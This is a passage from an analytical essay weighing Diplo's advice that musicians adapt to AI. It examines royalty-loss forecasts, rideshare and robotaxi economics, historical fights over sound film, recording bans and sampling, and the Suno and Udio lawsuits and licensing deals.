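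The consultants divided the societies' music royalties into segments. They projected how much each segment would bring in by 2028 if generative AI did not exist, and then estimated what share of it AI music would take. If rₛ is the projected royalty income of segment s and cₛ is the share lost to AI, the overall loss is

L = Σ rₛcₛ / Σ rₛ.

As a made-up example, if half of royalties came from streaming and AI took 40% of that half, while the other half lost 8%, the overall loss would be 24%. The result depends heavily on these loss rates (the cₛ values), and in 2024 there was very little AI listening to measure them from. PMP Strategy relied on market data, workshops and about 50 interviews with people in the music and audiovisual industries. They knew the business well, but they were guessing about software that had barely reached the market.

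The 24% loss is also relative to what songwriters would earn in 2028 without AI, not to what they earned when the study came out. If royalties would otherwise have grown by 5% a year from 2023, they would have been 28% higher by 2028. Losing 24% of that higher amount would leave songwriters with about 3% less than in 2023, before adjusting for inflation. That would still be a serious loss, but few people who read that a quarter of their income is at risk will realize that the figure isn't a fall from their current income.

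The more important problem for singers is that PMP Strategy excluded voice synthesis and cloning from the study because they mostly concern performers' rights. It also counted losses in music only where a fully AI-generated work replaces a human one. If a human songwriter and producer make a track with an AI vocal, the forecast includes no loss, even though a session singer may have lost the entire fee.

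According to MusicRadar, the study predicted that AI music would bring in 20% of streaming services' revenue by 2028. AI tracks get less than 0.5% of listening on Apple Music, and that share would have to grow more than forty-fold in about two years to reach 20%. Sudden growth is possible, but the forecast currently looks much too high.

A separate study for GEMA and SACEM, the German and French collecting societies, estimated that 27% of creators' revenue was at risk in the medium term, according to GEMA. It gives CISAC's similar forecast only limited support, because both were made for organisations that want AI companies to pay their members. Music Week's *Generative AI could hit music creators to the tune of €10 billion* notes that CISAC's forecast assumes unchanged regulation. The forecast was partly meant as a warning of what would happen if governments did nothing, so a smaller loss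 under new rules would not prove it wrong.

### What drivers earn

Published figures for drivers' pay differ more than twofold, even within one city. According to *Uber, Lyft & the City of Portland* (Zielinski and Buckley, 2026), Uber and Lyft say their drivers in Portland, Oregon, make $30 or more an hour. City staff cite research from the Center for Wage and Employment Dynamics that puts the average at just over $12, presumably after expenses. Portland's minimum wage is $16.30.

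The companies' figure covers only the time when a passenger is in the car. If a driver has a passenger for 60% of the working day, a rate of $30 an hour becomes $18, and the driver keeps $11 after about $7 an hour in costs. Both figures could therefore be roughly right, but only the lower one reflects what a musician could expect to earn per hour over a full working day.

The Uber-commissioned *Uber Rideshare Driver Earnings and Benchmarking Study* (HR&A Advisors, 2025) falls in between. It estimates that drivers in Portland grossed $29.08 an hour in 2024, including tips, and kept $21.82 after expenses. Drivers netted $23.01 an hour in Chicago and $21.29 in Philadelphia. HR&A counted waiting time if it led directly to an accepted ride. It left out waiting that ended with the driver turning down a request or logging off, which raises the hourly figures.

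The study also leaves out most of the fixed costs of owning a car and counts the extra costs of driving for Uber, such as fuel, maintenance and wear from mileage. This is reasonable for someone who would own the car anyway, but a musician who has to buy one first would earn less than HR&A's figure suggests.

Fuel has become more expensive since then. Gridwise's *The 2026 Gas Report* (2026) found that fuel took 17.4% of rideshare drivers' gross hourly pay in the first quarter of 2026, up from 13.2%. On gross pay of $29.08 an hour, the increase would cost a driver about $1.20 an hour. Gridwise tracks drivers' earnings and sells the data.

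Academic research has produced lower figures than Uber's study. UC Berkeley's *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (2024) found that, after expenses and excluding tips, the typical passenger driver earned less than the local minimum wage in Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Seattle. Its data are from January 2022, during a large Covid wave, so they are a poor guide to what drivers earn today.

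#### Replacing a singing fee

A singer in Portland would have to drive for about 4.6 hours at HR&A's rate, or a little over 8 hours at the rate the city cites, to replace each $100 of lost session income.

Suppose a demo singer used to earn $300 a week from an afternoon's recording. Earning that by driving would take nearly 14 hours at the higher rate and about 25 at the lower one. The comparison slightly overstates singing's advantage, because singers also spend unpaid time practising and finding clients. A songwriter who replaces the singer with a music generator saves almost the whole $300 each week, since the subscription costs the same whether it replaces one demo or several.

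At the city's figure, the singer would earn more in almost any ordinary job at Portland's minimum wage, where making the $300 would take about 18 hours. But drivers choose their own hours, which is useful for someone who has to be free for rehearsals and concerts. They also need little more than a car, a licence and a background check.

Driving is a realistic fallback because it is so easy to take up. Tax records analysed in *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) show that ridesharing greatly increased the rate at which people entered the taxi and limousine industry. According to NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment*, the number of workers rose from about 200,000 in 2013 to more than 1.2 million by 2019. But driving is just as easy to take up for everyone else who has lost work, and they all compete for the same passengers.

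### Whether robotaxis will take the driving job

Waymo is growing quickly but is still far from the point Diplo described, where everyone has one. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. At the end of October 2026, it was operating in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as coming next. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that included Nashville, the city that also offers the best evidence on AI demos.

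The most reliable count of rides comes from California, where Waymo has to report to the state regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. This was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the weekly peak in April. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles in the state without a passenger.

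Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo expected to pass a million rides a week by the end of the year. With California at its September level, the rest of the country would have to supply about 640,000 a week, far more than Waymo's national total of around 400,000 in February, so the company will probably miss its target. But at California's growth rate over the past year, rides would double in about 20 months, so Waymo could still change the driving job well within a musician's career.

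#### The effect on drivers so far

Robotaxis don't have to replace drivers to hurt them, because they can take enough passengers to lower everybody's pay. Yu and colleagues studied this in Wuhan, China, where the technology company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. They collected more than 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers' income and used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how income changed where robotaxis had an effect with how it changed where they did not. If Y is average income, the estimate is

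(Y after − Y before, with robotaxis) − (Y after − Y before, without them).

The subtraction removes changes that affected both groups, such as a bad month for the whole economy. Yu and colleagues found that robotaxis reduced drivers' daily income by 10.9% in the short run. Drivers they surveyed also reported longer hours, more stress and more interest in finding another job. The study is better evidence than most American figures, which only compare cities, though Wuhan's taxi trade may differ from Uber's in many ways.

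Those American figures are mixed. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* reports that hourly pay fell in four robotaxi cities between July 2024 and July 2025, by 3.8% in Phoenix, 4.7% in Los Angeles, 5.3% in Austin and 6.9% in San Francisco. It rose by 1.0% nationally. The changes in these cities were therefore 4.8 to 7.9 percentage points below the national change, though the national figure is a crude comparison for San Francisco. Trips per hour also fell faster in robotaxi cities, according to Gridwise (2026). In Atlanta, drivers have complained to their union of lower pay and longer waits since Waymo arrived. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that the union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to fund retraining.

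Newer data look better for drivers in San Francisco. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* found that they earned 16% more in the second quarter of 2026 than two years earlier. The median rider price stayed at $16.95, while the platform's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Uber and Lyft may have lowered their fees to keep drivers from leaving or to compete with Waymo. Quarterly earnings can also rise when drivers work longer hours or occasional drivers quit, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean better hourly pay. Gridwise says it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in the market.

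Diplo's assumption that there will be less driving work to fall back on is therefore plausible, and the evidence from Wuhan suggests that the decline can start early. But none of this evidence suggests that driving jobs will vanish within a few years. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) summarises a Nashville Scene article that anticipated lower incomes for the city's drivers once Waymo arrived. The article cited a study led by the engineering school's researchers to explain that robotaxis may not replace all drivers soon. Gridwise's chief executive predicts that human drivers will dominate for decades, though the company sells data about drivers and so has some interest in that outcome.

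Robotaxis are also easier to study than music generators. Waymo opens in one city at a time, so researchers can compare that city with others, whereas Suno became available to songwriters almost everywhere at once. To estimate Suno's effect on singers, researchers would probably have to compare types of work, for example by checking whether demo fees have fallen faster than fees for singing at weddings.

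### What happens when everyone adapts

Many musicians have already taken the first half of Diplo's advice. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, says he doesn't meet many producers and songwriters who aren't using it "at least a little bit". He has an interest in saying so and presumably meets many Suno customers, but Anderson describes Nashville similarly. Luminate's finding that 54% of American musicians have positive feelings about generative AI tools also fits, although musicians can like a tool without using it, or use it to find ideas without replacing a singer.

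"Adapt" becomes less valuable as career advice as more people use AI. Suppose 100 songwriters each make 10 demos a year, and recording artists choose 20 of these songs at random. A music generator lets a songwriter make 40 demos of the same quality. The average number of songs one songwriter places in a year then depends on how many of the others also use the generator.

| Who uses the generator | Songs this songwriter places per year |
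|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.20 |
| Only this songwriter | 0.78 |
| All 100 songwriters | 0.20 |
| Everyone except this songwriter | 0.05 |

The first songwriter to adopt the generator does very well, but that advantage disappears once everybody has it. They all then pay for subscriptions, and the artists have 4,000 demos to listen to. Anyone who refuses to use it does worst of all. In this example, Diplo is right that each songwriter should adapt, but wrong if he thinks adapting will protect their income.

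The example assumes that artists record the same number of songs however many demos they receive. If better demos led artists to record more or listeners to spend more on music, songwriters could gain as a group. A ride-hailing simulation in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) shows how much this kind of growth matters. Some drivers in it use AI agents to decide where to wait for passengers, and others follow the platform's guidance. Under one platform policy, each move that an AI-assisted driver made independently added only 0.13 to 0.27 trips to the market, and these drivers' gains came largely from other drivers' losses. Under a policy that left more drivers waiting for long periods, each such move added 0.82 to 1.40 trips, because the agents found passengers whom nobody would otherwise have served.

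Rowe's old demos may be like those extra trips, if artists record songs that would otherwise have gone unused. But when a songwriter uses Suno instead of hiring a singer for a demo, the singer loses the money the songwriter saves. Nobody has yet shown which is more common.

"Adapt" is also much better advice for songwriters and producers than for the singers they hire. A songwriter can use an AI vocal and keep the royalties from the song, but a demo singer who learns to use Suno has learned to make what clients can now make themselves. If Suno's Voices feature speeds up a singer's work, clients may ask for a lower price. Singers would probably gain more by moving towards concerts, teaching or writing their own songs, none of which Diplo mentioned.

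People can also drive without giving up music. HR&A found that 70% of Uber drivers in Chicago drove less than 30 hours a week, and many musicians already support themselves with a second job. A singer who loses some demo work could drive on weekday mornings, sing at weekends and never use Suno.

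## Whether technology has always won against musicians

Diplo claimed that technology wins every time, and in the best-known disputes of the past century the technology did nearly always spread. His claim leaves open who gets paid afterward, and the results of musicians' resistance varied much more. American cinema musicians got very little from an expensive publicity campaign, but a strike against record companies a decade later won payments that continue today.

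### "Espresso" and Napster

Diplo recalled that people used to be angry about Splice, then said Sabrina Carpenter's 2024 hit "Espresso" is "like two Splice loops". This is roughly true of the beat. MusicRadar reported that a couple of loops from Power Tools Sample Pack III form its core, but also praised the song's writing, especially the lyrics.

A producer known as Oliver made those loops. He has also heard his work in songs by BLACKPINK and Chappell Roan, according to Splice's *Oliver talks production tips, the “Espresso” sample, ’00s hip hop, and more*. Karaoke Version's *Espresso* credits four songwriters, including Carpenter. Oliver isn't one of them, so he presumably gets no share of the songwriting royalties, but he chose to offer his loops to other producers. The song shows that listeners don't mind ready-made loops, but it is little evidence about replacing singers, because Carpenter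 sings on it.

Napster is a stranger example because it lost in court. According to Midnight Rebels, the interview compared today's critics of AI to Metallica's drummer, Lars Ulrich, who fought Napster. The program let people copy music files from one another's computers for free, and it had about 60 million users at its peak. HISTORY.com's *The death spiral of Napster begins* (2009) says that Metallica sued after finding an unreleased song on Napster, and that Dr. Dre soon sued too. The record companies' own lawsuit then shut Napster down.

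In February 2001 a federal appeals court rejected Napster's defence that the copying was fair use and refused to set up a payment system that would have let the company stay in business. The U.S. Copyright Office's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* reports that the judges accepted evidence that Napster had reduced CD sales and made it harder for the labels to start selling music online. Napster's backers had hoped that Congress would change the law once politicians' children showed their parents how good the program was. Napster shut down in July 2001 and declared bankruptcy the following year (Michigan Public, 2013).

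Diplo could reply that digital distribution won anyway, and it did, but under licence. The *Global Music Report* (2026) from IFPI, the record labels' trade body, says streaming brought in 69.6% of the industry's $31.7 billion in 2025. Some of that money reaches performers. Labels paid 34.8% of their revenue to artists in 2023, according to IFPI's figures in WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*.

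Winning in court didn't save the old business, though. Global revenue fell 41%, from $22.3 billion in 1999 to $13.1 billion in 2014. The 2025 total is a record only before adjusting for inflation, since $22.3 billion in 1999 would be worth more than $40 billion now. In the United States, Scherer (2021) found that inflation-adjusted spending on music in 2019 was half its 1999 peak.

Whether technology won here depends on what counts as the technology. Napster failed but digital distribution succeeded, and if the technology is defined broadly enough, one can nearly always say afterwards that it won. Paid downloads were once a new technology too, but revenue from downloads and other minor digital formats has now fallen for 13 years in a row, while revenue from vinyl has grown for 19.

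### Cinema orchestras and sound film

Cinemas hired musicians to accompany silent films. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), a history of the American musicians' union, credits the film industry with a tenfold increase in the number of theatre musicians. So most of the jobs that sound film destroyed had come from another recent invention, silent film.

In 1926 Warner Brothers introduced the Vitaphone, which synchronised a record with the film. Leaders of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) feared for musicians' jobs in theatres, which were among the best in the profession, but hoped that the public would tire of sound films. Leiter's figures show that this did not happen.

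| Year | Musicians working in American theatres |
|---|---|
| 1926 | 22,000 |
| 1929 | Just over 19,000 |
| 1930 | Under 14,000 |
| 1934 | 4,100 |

*The Birth of the Talkies* quotes government statisticians' estimate that 9,885 musicians, about half of the total, lost their theatre jobs in two years. The Depression began in the same period and must have added to the losses. But cinemas were doing well at first, and they had a strong financial reason to switch to recorded sound. A 15-piece orchestra cost about $900 a week, so a sound system for a large cinema, at $13,500 to $15,000, cost the same as 15 to 17 weeks of the orchestra's wages.

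The timing in Scotland also suggests that sound film was the main cause. Izod reports in *Screen Tests* that 70 Scottish musicians were out of work in September 1929, when 14 cinemas had sound. A year later nearly 500 were out of work, and only 27 cinemas still lacked sound. In July 1931 the labour minister told Parliament that 4,478 musicians across Britain had registered as unemployed, but that she had no information on how many had lost work to talking films (Hansard, 1931).

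Few of these people could adapt as Diplo recommends. The film studios created about 200 jobs for musicians, paying $500 a week, and hundreds of players travelled to Los Angeles for them and went home again. One pianist, who had earned about $40 a week in a small theatre, took the civil-service examination to become a translator after months without work. In Britain, Ethel Snowden, the wife of the Chancellor of the Exchequer, asked whether unemployed musicians might be better employed as "butchers, bakers, or candle-stick-makers". Musicians resented her suggestion, as they later resented Diplo's line about Uber.

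Some other workers gained from sound film. Membership of the union for stagehands and projectionists rose from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, because a sound projector needed two licensed operators. Hollywood also badly needed songs, and Fox paid George and Ira Gershwin $100,000 to write for their first sound picture. Songwriters did well while performers lost their jobs, and AI demos are likely to follow the same pattern. The historian James Kraft concluded that some musicians found fame and fortune, "but for the majority the change meant dislocation", as quoted in H-Soz-Kult's *A New Sound of Music*.

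#### The campaign against the robots

The AFM's president, Joseph Weber, responded with a publicity campaign. In 1929 the union placed an advertisement in some 600 newspapers showing a robot plucking a harp beside a howling dog, as Time's *Weber v. Robots* described. Members paid for the campaign through a 2% tax, according to Local 802 AFM's *Musicians vs. the Talkies*. The next year the union founded the Music Defense League, which was open to anyone, and over three million people joined by mailing in a coupon.

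Leiter puts the cost of the League's campaign at nearly a million dollars over two years, while Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* puts it at over $500,000. The campaign achieved very little, though Leiter thinks it slowed the loss of jobs somewhat. Existing contracts also protected some orchestras for a while. Musicians in San Francisco sued to make theatres with sound equipment employ live players as well, but lost.

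This episode is good evidence for Diplo's distrust of what people say they want. Signing a coupon committed people to nothing, and the public kept going to the talkies. But audiences may have missed the musicians and still preferred the talkies because they could hear the actors speak, whereas an AI vocal gives listeners no comparable benefit.

Members in St. Louis had wanted to refuse to record any music for films. Weber opposed this because he thought nobody could block an invention permanently, and because the studios could lure good players out of the union. He warned that a union would ruin itself if it "set its face against progress", a view Diplo would probably share.

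### The recording ban of 1942–44

James Petrillo, who led the union in Chicago, disagreed with Weber. He had argued since 1929 that musicians differed from other workers who lost jobs to machines, because they were making the recordings that replaced them and could stop. The threat to stop recording had already worked once on its own. In 1937, under pressure from the AFM, a group of radio stations agreed to spend an extra $1.5 million a year on live music, according to Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*.

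By 1942 Petrillo was president of the whole union. He worried mainly that records played on radio and jukeboxes were replacing live musicians, and on 1 August he stopped union members from recording. The University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942* identifies royalties on recorded performances as the central issue. In a Gallup poll, 73% wanted the government to take legal action against him and 12% did not.

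The record companies had stockpiled recordings. They also reissued old ones and imported others from Mexico and Cuba. In 1942 they even used singers as substitutes for instrumentalists, recording lead singers over vocal groups that imitated instruments, until Petrillo warned the leading singers to stop.

Decca gave in first, signing in September 1943, and began recording almost all the new songs. Columbia and RCA Victor held out for another year. Then the violinist Jascha Heifetz ended his exclusive contract with RCA and signed with Decca, and both companies feared that more of their artists would follow. They settled in November 1944, a month after Petrillo turned down President Roosevelt's request to end the strike.

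Under the agreements, the companies paid from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, or about 0.7% to 2.5% of the price. The money went into a union fund that paid musicians to play live. A new law restricted such funds in 1947, and after a second recording ban in 1948, the union and the companies created a trust fund with an independent trustee.

The three major labels still pay into that fund, which puts on thousands of free performances a year, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund's *Our Mission*. Music Connection reports that it has distributed about $620 million since 1948. That averages roughly $8 million a year, which isn't much for a whole profession. But the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022) also traces musicians' pension and residual payments to the two strikes.

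Some musicians think Petrillo made a bad bargain. Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) calls him the enemy of the recording musicians. They lost millions of dollars in wages during the strike, and the royalties went to the fund instead of to the people who had played on the records.

He also failed to stop radio stations from playing records. In 1946 Congress passed the Lea Act, which restricted the union's power to make stations hire extra musicians, and the number of staff musicians in radio later fell substantially. British musicians had more success. Cloonan's *Getting the Needle* describes how their union took part in "needletime" agreements, which limited how much recorded music the BBC could broadcast. The limits lasted from the 1930s to the late 1980s.

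### The synthesizer motion of 1982

The story of the British Musicians' Union trying to ban synthesizers fits Diplo's view best, at least as people usually tell it. Barry Manilow toured the UK in January 1982 with synthesizers in place of an orchestra. On 23 May the union's Central London branch passed a motion to ban electronic devices "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments". According to MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths*, the union's members particularly feared that technicians would replace the orchestras in West End theatres.

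The branch's motion never became national union policy. MusicRadar says that an executive committee passed a resolution to ban synths later that year, but *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* (Duxson, 2022) describes a more nuanced resolution in November.

Synthesizers became standard, and the motion had no obvious benefit for the musicians. Neither account gives figures for lost jobs, so it is hard to say whether the musicians were wrong to worry. People laugh at the motion now because synthesizers produced a lot of good music, but that music would not have replaced a violinist's lost touring job. Some musicians could switch instruments, since a synthesizer also needs a player.

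### Sampling after 1991

A sampler copies a piece of recorded sound so that a producer can play it back in a new song. In the 1980s, hip-hop producers often sampled other people's records without permission. The owners of those records feared that others would profit from their work without paying, and SZA now has a similar fear about AI.

The case that changed this was Gilbert O'Sullivan's lawsuit over the rapper Biz Markie's sampling of his song "Alone Again (Naturally)". Duffy (1991), in *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc*, opened his ruling for O'Sullivan with "Thou shalt not steal". He noted that the defendants knew they needed a licence and had asked for one before the album came out, according to CLL's *All Samples Cleared*. He ordered the record off the shelves and referred the matter to prosecutors.

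IPWatchdog's *No Infringement Intended* (2025) criticises the ruling for treating any unauthorised sample as theft, however short or altered. After the ruling, producers normally cleared and paid for samples. Hip-hop hits contained fewer samples on average in the early 1990s than in the late 1980s, though fashion may have been part of the reason. The effect on musicians' employment is harder to determine, since a producer who couldn't afford to sample an old drum recording might have hired a drummer or programmed a drum machine.

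So producers kept their samplers but had to start paying for samples. The money goes to the owners of the song and the recording, who may not include the people who played on it. Splice, Diplo's own example, probably owes part of its success to this ruling, in a lawsuit that a musician won, because its loops are much more valuable when unauthorised samples can get a record withdrawn.

### The inventions nobody remembers

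All of these stories are famous, which makes them a biased sample. People remember the machines that changed music and forget most of those that failed, so technology looks more successful than it was. Suppose that a share p of inventions succeed, and that people remember a share a of the successes and b of the failures. The success rate among the inventions they remember is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

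If only 40% succeed, but people remember every success and one failure in ten, they will think that 87% succeeded.

One forgotten failure was an early attempt to replace cinema musicians with machines. Before sound film, manufacturers sold theatre owners mechanical instruments that could do the musicians' job. According to *Music and Sound in Silent Film*, musicians were the largest part of a theatre's music costs, so owners had good reason to buy them. Yet mechanical accompaniment didn't become the norm until the late 1920s, and until then cinemas hired thousands more musicians. A pianist who quit in 1912 because he expected machines to replace him would have been right eventually, but he would have missed more than a decade of good work.

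"Every time" is therefore too strong. It is reasonable to say that a useful and cheap technology usually spreads, and that musicians rarely stop it by objecting. That supports Diplo's advice to learn the software, but not his advice to stop fighting. O'Sullivan didn't end sampling and Petrillo didn't end recording, but both got money that their opponents had not wanted to pay.

### How AI vocals differ from earlier machines

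Sound film is the closest precedent for the economics of AI vocals. In both cases, buyers of musical work can replace wages with a much smaller expense, while audiences pay about the same. Petrillo's complaint that musicians were making the machine that replaced them also fits AI well, since Suno could not generate vocals without the recordings it trained on. Artists' representatives made the same complaint more angrily in a February 2026 open letter, writing that "Suno built its business on our backs", as MusicRadar reported.

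But the earlier machines all needed somebody to perform. An orchestra had to record a film's soundtrack once before every cinema could play it, and a sampler needs an existing recording. A music generator also needs past performances for its training, but once trained, it can produce new music without anyone performing it.

This makes a strike like Petrillo's much less promising. In 1948 the record companies had stockpiled enough recordings to last for years, but they couldn't record the latest hit songs without musicians. Suno can generate vocals for a new song the day somebody writes it. If every session singer in Nashville refused to work tomorrow, songwriters would probably use more AI.

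Musicians' remaining leverage is mostly over the recordings that developers train on, so Napster and sampling are better guides than the recording ban. They are still imperfect guides, because anyone could hear O'Sullivan's piano in Biz Markie's song, whereas an AI vocal may contain nothing a particular singer would recognise. The law on training is still unsettled in many current lawsuits. Permission to train usually has to come from whoever owns the recording, and a session singer who took a flat fee for a chorus twenty years ago probably doesn't own it. A label could therefore license that voice to an AI company without asking the singer or paying them more.

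## What lawsuits, contracts and platform rules have changed

Universal, Warner and Sony, the three major record labels, sued both Suno and Udio in June 2024. By the end of November 2025, Universal had a licensing deal with Udio, and Warner had deals with both companies. So some of the fighting that Diplo called a waste of time had already worked, at least for the labels, when Wall published the interview four months later, though it is much less clear that it has worked for singers.

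### Which labels are still suing

Headlines about "the labels" settling have confused many people, because each label has treated the two companies differently. This was the position at the start of December 2026:

| Label | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | No licence, two lawsuits pending | Settled and licensed in October 2025 |
| Warner | Settled and licensed in November 2025 | Settled and licensed in November 2025 |
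| Sony | No licence, two lawsuits pending | No licence, two lawsuits pending |

Each dispute has two lawsuits because the judges refused to let the labels add thousands of recordings to the original cases. Sony's second suit against Udio, filed in July, covers 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. Universal and Sony's first suit against Suno covers 560 recordings. In September, they filed a second over 60,202 recordings, as PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports.

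American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work, so the larger suit could in theory cost Suno

60,202 × $150,000 ≈ $9.0 billion.

The usual minimum is $750 per work, or about $45 million in total. Suno raised $400 million in June, so it could survive paying that but not the larger figure. Complete Music Update's *Sony Music sues Udio for a second time* (2026) argues that the risk of enormous damages gives Udio a strong reason to negotiate a licence now, and the same must be true of Suno.

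The lawsuits have also produced better evidence about training than The Atlantic's search tool could. Sony inspected Udio's training data and found hundreds of thousands of its own recordings there, using audio fingerprinting, which matches recordings by their sound. Universal and Sony found that Suno had trained on millions of their recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*. SZA records for RCA, a Sony label, so some of her songs may be among the recordings Sony found.

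Suno hardly disputes the basic facts. In October it admitted again that it had used a program called YT-DLP to download training audio from YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It argues that this was legal.

A decision is still some way off. In the first Suno case, motions that could decide it without a trial are due by 22 June 2027, and Suno has asked the court to pause the second case until the judge rules on fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Sony and Udio are still exchanging evidence. A judge has given Udio until 18 December to hand over a sample of its users' prompts and the resulting songs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026).

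### What courts have decided about training

No American court has yet decided whether training a music generator on unlicensed recordings is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California sided with AI companies that had trained language models on books. Their rulings still gave record labels two arguments, one of which is that a company loses the fair use defence if it trains on pirated copies. The labels say Suno and Udio did this by "stream ripping", or saving songs from YouTube despite technical measures meant to prevent it.

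The other argument is market dilution, the claim that large numbers of AI songs could reduce what human recordings earn even if none of them copies a particular record. This is the closest that copyright law comes to addressing the complaint of a singer who has lost work to software. But AI songs get less than 0.5% of listening on Apple Music, which makes the argument harder for the labels. Sony will have to show that the harm is greater than that figure suggests, or will be in the future.

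The labels got some encouragement in September 2026, when a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a company that had copied legal summaries to train a search tool. The recording industry's trade body had supported ROSS's opponent, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). Suno can argue that its case is different because ROSS's tool found existing legal texts and didn't generate new ones.

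#### GEMA against Suno

Suno suffered its first major defeat in Munich on 31 July 2026. GEMA, the German collecting society, had sued over six compositions, including Alphaville's "Forever Young" and Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool". According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), GEMA gave Suno's v3.5 and v4 models the title, lyrics and musical style of each song but no melody. It repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times and submitted the outputs that most resembled the originals as evidence.

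The court concluded that the models had memorised the songs. It also applied American law to the training, which had taken place in the United States, and found that all four fair use factors favoured the composers. It ordered Suno to stop using the six works, disclose the extent of its infringement and pay damages, which it has yet to set.

GEMA's test is good evidence that the models could reproduce these songs, but poor evidence of how often they do. If a prompt has a chance q of producing a close match, the chance of at least one match in n attempts is

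1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A model that reproduced the tune in only 1% of attempts would have an 83% chance of doing so at least once in 176 attempts, so it would probably have failed the test. Users are also unlikely to enter the whole lyric of "Daddy Cool" by accident. But the rarity of the matches matters less to the finding of memorisation, because a model can hardly reproduce a melody that wasn't in the prompt unless it has stored the melody in some form.

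The ruling isn't final. Suno told the press that it rests on "a fundamental mischaracterization" of the technology and of American law, and that the company could appeal (Green, 2026, *Humans 1, AI 0*). An American judge doesn't have to follow a German court's view of fair use. The case was also about compositions, so even if GEMA wins on appeal, the money will go to songwriters and publishers, not to the people who sang "Daddy Cool".

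Suno announced a licensing deal with the German music company BMG within three weeks of the judgment. Companies rarely negotiate such a deal so quickly, so the talks had probably begun before the judgment, with both sides knowing that it was coming.

### What the settlements changed in the software

Universal's settlement with Udio stopped downloads from the version that made Diplo's goth beats. Universal's artists can choose whether to join the new licensed platform. Those who do are supposed to be paid both for the training and for the AI songs based on their work, according to Electronic Groove's *UMG and Udio resolve lawsuit, announce AI music platform for 2026*.

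Warner's deal with Suno changed how Suno trains its models more than what users can do. Suno kept downloads but capped them. Suno's Jack Brody said the company had trained its v6 models from scratch on licensed data from its partners, user data, and "the accumulation of all the learnings that have gone into it".

Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that Universal and Sony accuse Suno of finding an indirect way to train v6 on unlicensed music. Brody's mention of user data suggests that Suno may have trained v6 on songs people made with its older models. Those songs could carry over patterns the older models derived from unlicensed recordings. This is a guess about how the labels might argue their case, and the court has not ruled on it.

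It is also unclear how much say Warner's musicians had. Boisvert (2026), in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*, reports that neither company disclosed how many songs Warner provided or whether artists could opt out of the training. Brody said that Suno did not choose the songs. Suno also plans products that let users play with licensed songs directly, which it promises will include only artists who opt in. An artist could therefore refuse to let fans remix a song that Warner has already provided for training.

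#### The musicians' union sues the labels

Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform* reports that Warner promised new income for "artists and songwriters" when it settled with Udio. That phrase leaves out the session musicians who played on the records. On 5 June 2026 their union, the American Federation of Musicians, sued Universal over its deal with Udio and Warner over its deals with both companies.

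The union relies on Article 21 of its agreement with the labels. When a label licenses a recording for a purpose the agreement doesn't cover, it has to notify the union and pay the musicians who worked on it. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*, the AFM argues that AI training is such a "new use", and that the labels licensed thousands of recordings covered by the agreement. The AFM's complaint is much like the labels' own complaint that Suno used their recordings without paying.

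Universal said it wanted to resolve the matter through negotiation, while Warner was disappointed that the union had sued, Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026) reported. Warner has since asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*.

If the AFM wins, session players will get a share of the AI money under a clause that earlier negotiators wrote without AI music generators in mind. The union would benefit from Petrillo's habit of demanding payment for new technology. But the AFM represents instrumentalists, and session singers on major-label records usually work under a different union's contract, so the suit would help the guitarist on an old hit more directly than the backing singer.

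### Who owns a track with an AI vocal

American copyright law gives producers a legal reason to hire a human singer. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that a prompt alone doesn't make the user the author of what an AI generates, because the user doesn't control how the software turns the prompt into a finished work.

The Office compared trying again and again until you get something you like to re-rolling dice. More attempts give people more to choose from but no more control over each result. So if Diplo generates forty vocals and picks the best one, his skill at choosing doesn't make him its author.

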